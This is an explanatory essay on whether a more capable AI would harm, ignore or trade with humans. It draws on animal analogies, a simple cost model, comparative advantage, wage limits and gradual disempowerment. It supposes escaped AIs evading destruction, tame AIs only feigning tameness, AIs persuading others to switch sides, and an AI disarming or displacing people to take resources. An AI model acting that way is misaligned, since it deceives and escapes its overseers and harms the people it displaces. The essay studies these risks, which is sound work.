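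If some AIs escaped and began to multiply, imperfect attempts to destroy them would favour those that were best at surviving, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, points out that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. He nevertheless expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins outright, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans are an exception among predators, since they helped to wipe out many large animals. But he argues that people would have tame AIs to defend them against the escaped ones, whereas those animals had no such allies. This defence would fail if the tame AIs were only pretending to be tame, or if the escaped ones could persuade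 them to change sides.

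## Would a more powerful AI harm humans, ignore them or cooperate?

Some optimists think an AI more powerful than humans would probably not subdue or kill them, even if its goals conflicted with theirs. They argue that when one species is much stronger than another, the two usually help, avoid or ignore each other. The stronger species only occasionally wipes out the weaker one, and the optimists see no reason why AI should be different.

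### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One argument that a more powerful AI might cooperate with humans compares us to honeybees. In 10,000 BC, humans' future abilities might have seemed like a threat to bees. People could now exterminate honeybees if they tried, but farmers need them to pollinate crops, so beekeepers house them and treat their diseases. The stronger animal doesn't have to be friendly. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. Similarly, an AI that wanted a rare orchid might find it cheaper to pay people to search for it than to build robots.

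Jellyfish are an example of a threat that humans avoid rather than fight. They sting swimmers and clog the cooling systems of power stations, but nobody tries to exterminate them because it is easier to swim elsewhere or fit a filter. Fighting also tends to do more harm to the attacker the longer it goes on, since a desperate opponent hits back. Rival gangs often divide up a city for this reason.

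People hardly ever think about most species, such as plankton. An AI whose only goal was to master the board game Go might take as little interest in humans. The optimists accept that other goals, such as turning the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment, would be disastrous.

Their examples are less comforting on closer inspection. Beekeepers look after honeybees, but many wild bees have fared badly. The rusty patched bumblebee has disappeared from almost 90% of its former range in North America, though the people who sprayed and ploughed its habitat mostly were not hostile to it. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel has also made the sea's surface about 30% more acidic, which makes it harder for some plankton to build their shells.

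### Which relationships count?

Humans ignore most of the millions of species on Earth, but most of those species have nothing that humans want. A better guide to how a more powerful AI might treat humans is what happened to animals that lived where people wanted to farm, mine or build. Those animals, including gorillas, have often done badly.

If an AI wanted land, energy and metals, humans would be in the position of those animals, because they already occupy or use much of what is available. At first, an AI would probably want the places where people live, since these have the power lines, ports and factories, though it might later prefer deserts, the open sea or space.

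People can also wipe out a species by accident. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts, perhaps trillions strong, stripped farms across the American plains. Farmers burned and crushed them with little effect. Yet the last recorded sighting of a live one was in 1902. The most likely explanation is that settlers unintentionally wiped them out by ploughing and grazing the river valleys where the locusts laid their eggs.

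### Does more power make harm more likely?

The optimists argue that even if AI were far more capable than any animal, that alone wouldn't make it more likely to harm people. They reason that greater capability would make it easier to get rid of people, but also easier to avoid them. For example, a diver with a device that killed only the jellyfish in her path would have no reason to clear the whole sea.

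That conclusion doesn't follow, even if both options become cheaper at the same rate. Suppose people occupy something an AI wants, which is worth V to it. Removing them would cost R, and working around them would cost A. The AI does better by removing them if V − R is greater than −A, or in other words if

V > R − A

Suppose that removing people would bring the AI a gain of 20 (V) and a loss of 100 (R), while working around them would bring a loss of 10 (A). Removing them would leave the AI 80 worse off and working around them only 10 worse off, so it leaves them alone. If the AI becomes ten times more capable, R falls to 10 and A to 1. Removing people would now leave it 10 better off, while working around them would still leave it 1 worse off, so it removes them, even though R and A fell in the same proportion.

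A more powerful AI might still leave humans alone if it had less to gain from taking their resources as it improved. An AI that could collect sunlight in space, for example, might lose interest in farmland. It might also be deterred by the risk of retaliation if people had become more capable too, perhaps with the help of friendly AIs. But human resources could just as well become more valuable to an AI as it improved. Stone Age people had no use for the coltan under the gorillas' forests, but their more capable descendants dug it up. Fear of retaliation is not a reliable protection either, because an AI that feared people might try to disarm them first.

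An AI that cared about people would have a reason not to harm them, and that reason would not weaken as the AI became more capable. A comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* cites an argument by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that a superintelligence might care about humans a little. Even slight concern could be enough for it to spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources.

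Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, the same share as $77 out of $170 billion, and billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks. He is right that a request being small is not enough without some concern for the person asking. But a billionaire who cared even slightly about a stranger's life would pay $77 to save it, so the comparison doesn't refute Christiano and Shulman's argument. Whether an AI would care at all depends on how people train it.

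### Why people don't trade with ants

An AI that cared nothing for people might still trade with them. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) answers the common objection that people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall, so the lack of trade must have another reason. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria.

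Grace thinks the main reason people don't hire ants is that they can't talk to them. Nobody can tell a colony what to clean or promise it sugar afterwards, and an ant might not remember the bargain. AI and humans can already talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this barrier. Even a party with no useful skills could trade by getting out of the way. If ants understood the offer, people would gladly give them honey in the garden to leave the kitchen, and an AI might similarly pay a village to move.

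Grace acknowledges that the comparison also has a less hopeful side, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI might eventually do everything that people can. Being able to talk doesn't guarantee fair dealing, either. European settlers often negotiated with Native Americans before taking their land.

### Comparative advantage

According to an argument from economics, trade between people and AI could continue even if AI were better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses a doctor as an example. Suppose that a certain amount of computing power, used for an hour, could run either an AI doctor whose work is worth $1,000 or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000, and that a human doctor's hour is worth $200. Using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. It is better to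 let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

Comparative advantage depends on how good each party is at a job compared with the other things it could be doing. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, however weak they are overall.

Comparative advantage has been a good guide to trade between countries, but it assumes that each side is free to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with the economist David Ricardo's original example, in which England and Portugal both gain by specialising in cloth or wine instead of each making everything itself. If England conquered Portugal, England's dictator would still want the Portuguese to do whatever work they did best, but he could keep the proceeds. An AI strong enough to take what it wanted could do the same with humans.

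### How low could wages go?

Even a free and peaceful trade might not pay people enough to live on. Suppose that any employer can hire as much AI labour as it likes for c dollars an hour, and that the AI produces q times as much in an hour as a person. Matching one hour of the person's work then costs c/q, and no employer who cares only about output will pay the person more than that:

highest wage = c/q

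If c is $1 and q is 10, the most a person can earn is 10 cents an hour, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. Comparative advantage still holds, since an employer might hire the person for 9 cents an hour. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, nothing in economics guarantees that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level.

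Scarce computing power could change this result by raising c, the price of AI labour, which depends on what the highest bidder will pay as well as on the cost of electricity. In Smith's example, an hour of AI costs $2,000 because engineering firms will pay that much, and q is 5. The limit on the doctor's wage is then $400, which is more than her work is worth, so the AI doesn't threaten her job. The price would have to fall below $1,000 to push her pay below $200, and at $1 she could earn no more than 20 cents an hour.

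Much therefore depends on whether AI labour stays expensive. Smith thinks it could, because a society made richer by AI would keep finding more valuable uses for it. He also cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A critic quoted in *What about the horses* replies that nobody has to ration AIs, because a company could take the money needed to keep one human worker alive and instead build and run a new AI that did the job much better. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, likewise warns that AI able to replace workers at every task could affect wages very differently from past automation, which raised them on average.

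In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models what would happen in the long run if AI could do every job and computing power kept growing. In his model, a person's wage can't rise above the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose an extra unit of computing power adds $2 to the economy's output, and replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes 20 units. Then the plumber earns at most $40 an hour. If computing power grows a millionfold, the economy grows about as much, but the plumber still earns no more than $40 an hour.

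Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AGI, while workers' share of all income falls towards zero. In this scenario, people would be comfortable but economically unimportant. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the argument about ants, since in both cases people keep some work because the stronger party has better things to do.

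By Restrepo's estimates, computing power is still very scarce. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. With Moravec's much lower estimate, the ratio would be only about 80. Both ratios may overstate humans' advantage, because an AI doesn't necessarily need a brain's worth of computing to do one person's job.

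People might keep manual work longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions to reflect Moravec's observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are often much harder for computers than mathematics. If some essential physical jobs need enormous amounts of computing, and computing is limited, people would continue to do those jobs and keep a share of the economy's income.

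A wage is also worth only what it can buy. Only AI needs computing power, but people and AI both need energy and land. Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food. He mentions the Indian famines of the late 1800s, which are thought to have been made worse by cash crops grown for distant buyers. When he reposted his essay in 2026, Smith stressed that AI using up the land and energy people need was a greater economic danger than AI taking every job.

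### What happened to horses

The number of horses in the United States collapsed between the 1910s and 1960, which shows how quickly useful workers can become unnecessary. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that horses had remained just as indispensable through the preceding decades of railways and factories. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but each one needed a stable and somebody's time every day, and owners had better uses for both once lorries and tractors were available.

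The economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace human workers as tractors had replaced horses. His warning looked plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since, and typical wages have not fallen after adjusting for inflation.

One likely reason is that people can use new machines. A labourer who learns to drive a digger can move far more earth, whereas a horse gains nothing from a digger. This protects people as long as the digger needs a driver. A comment on *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a simple model in which technology that helps workers competes with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2% a year and the second by 10%, the machines' advantage over an assisted worker doubles about every nine years, and eventually no worker is worth hiring. So the past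 two centuries are good evidence that automation can raise wages, but only while people remain part of the process.

Unlike horses, humans who lost their jobs to AI would still have property and political rights, at least at first. Horses had no say in what happened to them and bred only when their owners let them. Their numbers later recovered somewhat, to about 6.65 million by one reader's unsourced figure, largely because people enjoy riding them.

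### Losing influence without a fight

People might lose control of their future even if no AI attacked them or broke a law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill most of these roles, the people who run companies and governments would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted.

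Each step could look sensible at the time, as it did to the managers in Hendrycks's story who stopped checking their AI's advertisements to save money. Each step would also be hard to reverse, because if firms stopped hiring people for a kind of work, young people would not train for it, and after a few years hardly anyone could take the work back from the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In terms of the three fates, they are displaced but not replaced. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction without anyone having planned it.

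They see an early example in states that live on oil money. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens and so less need to listen to them. It can keep power by paying off the elite and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. It might also have AI police and soldiers, which would obey orders to fire on a crowd, orders that human soldiers have sometimes refused.

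### Can the law protect people nobody needs?

Societies already protect many people who do no paid work. Most people over 70 in rich countries are retired, but governments pay them pensions, courts protect their savings, and politicians compete for their votes. Smith expects that if AI threatens people's lives, governments will limit the resources it can use or tax its owners. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people received 1% of the income, they would have as much in total as everyone earns today. That would be enough to meet their needs, as long as land and energy stayed affordable.

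Norway shows that easy money need not corrupt a state. It has earned a fortune from oil since the 1970s, put much of the money in a public fund, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil. Countries that found oil under a king or a dictator have mostly stayed undemocratic.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could not safely rely on governments to share out the wealth, because if everyone lived on state payments, they would depend completely on the state's goodwill while having less to bargain with. Pensioners are only a partial counterexample, because they live among workers who are their children and who expect to be old one day, and no country has ever had a population in which almost nobody was needed.

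Legal rights also depend on somebody to enforce them. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, which came to more than $100 million, but the ruling did not return the land. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills.

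An AI with goals of its own might still respect human property if it needed the same legal system to deal with other AIs. Robbing people could make the other AIs worry that their own property was unsafe. This would give humans some protection, but only if the AIs didn't treat human property rights as separate from their own. American settlers, for example, had secure property rights among themselves while they were taking Native American land.

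The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios like this one underestimate how much people would resist and include only the kinds of feedback that make matters worse. People who feared for their jobs or their children might strike, vote for bans or boycott companies. He doesn't claim that such resistance would end well, since he expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheavals of its own.

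Jedlička is right that people rarely accept such losses quietly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Both views could be right at different times. A strike works when the employer needs its workers, and a protest is more likely to succeed when soldiers might change sides. People would therefore have the most power to write protections into law, such as limits on data centres or a public share in AI profits, before AI took over most of the work.
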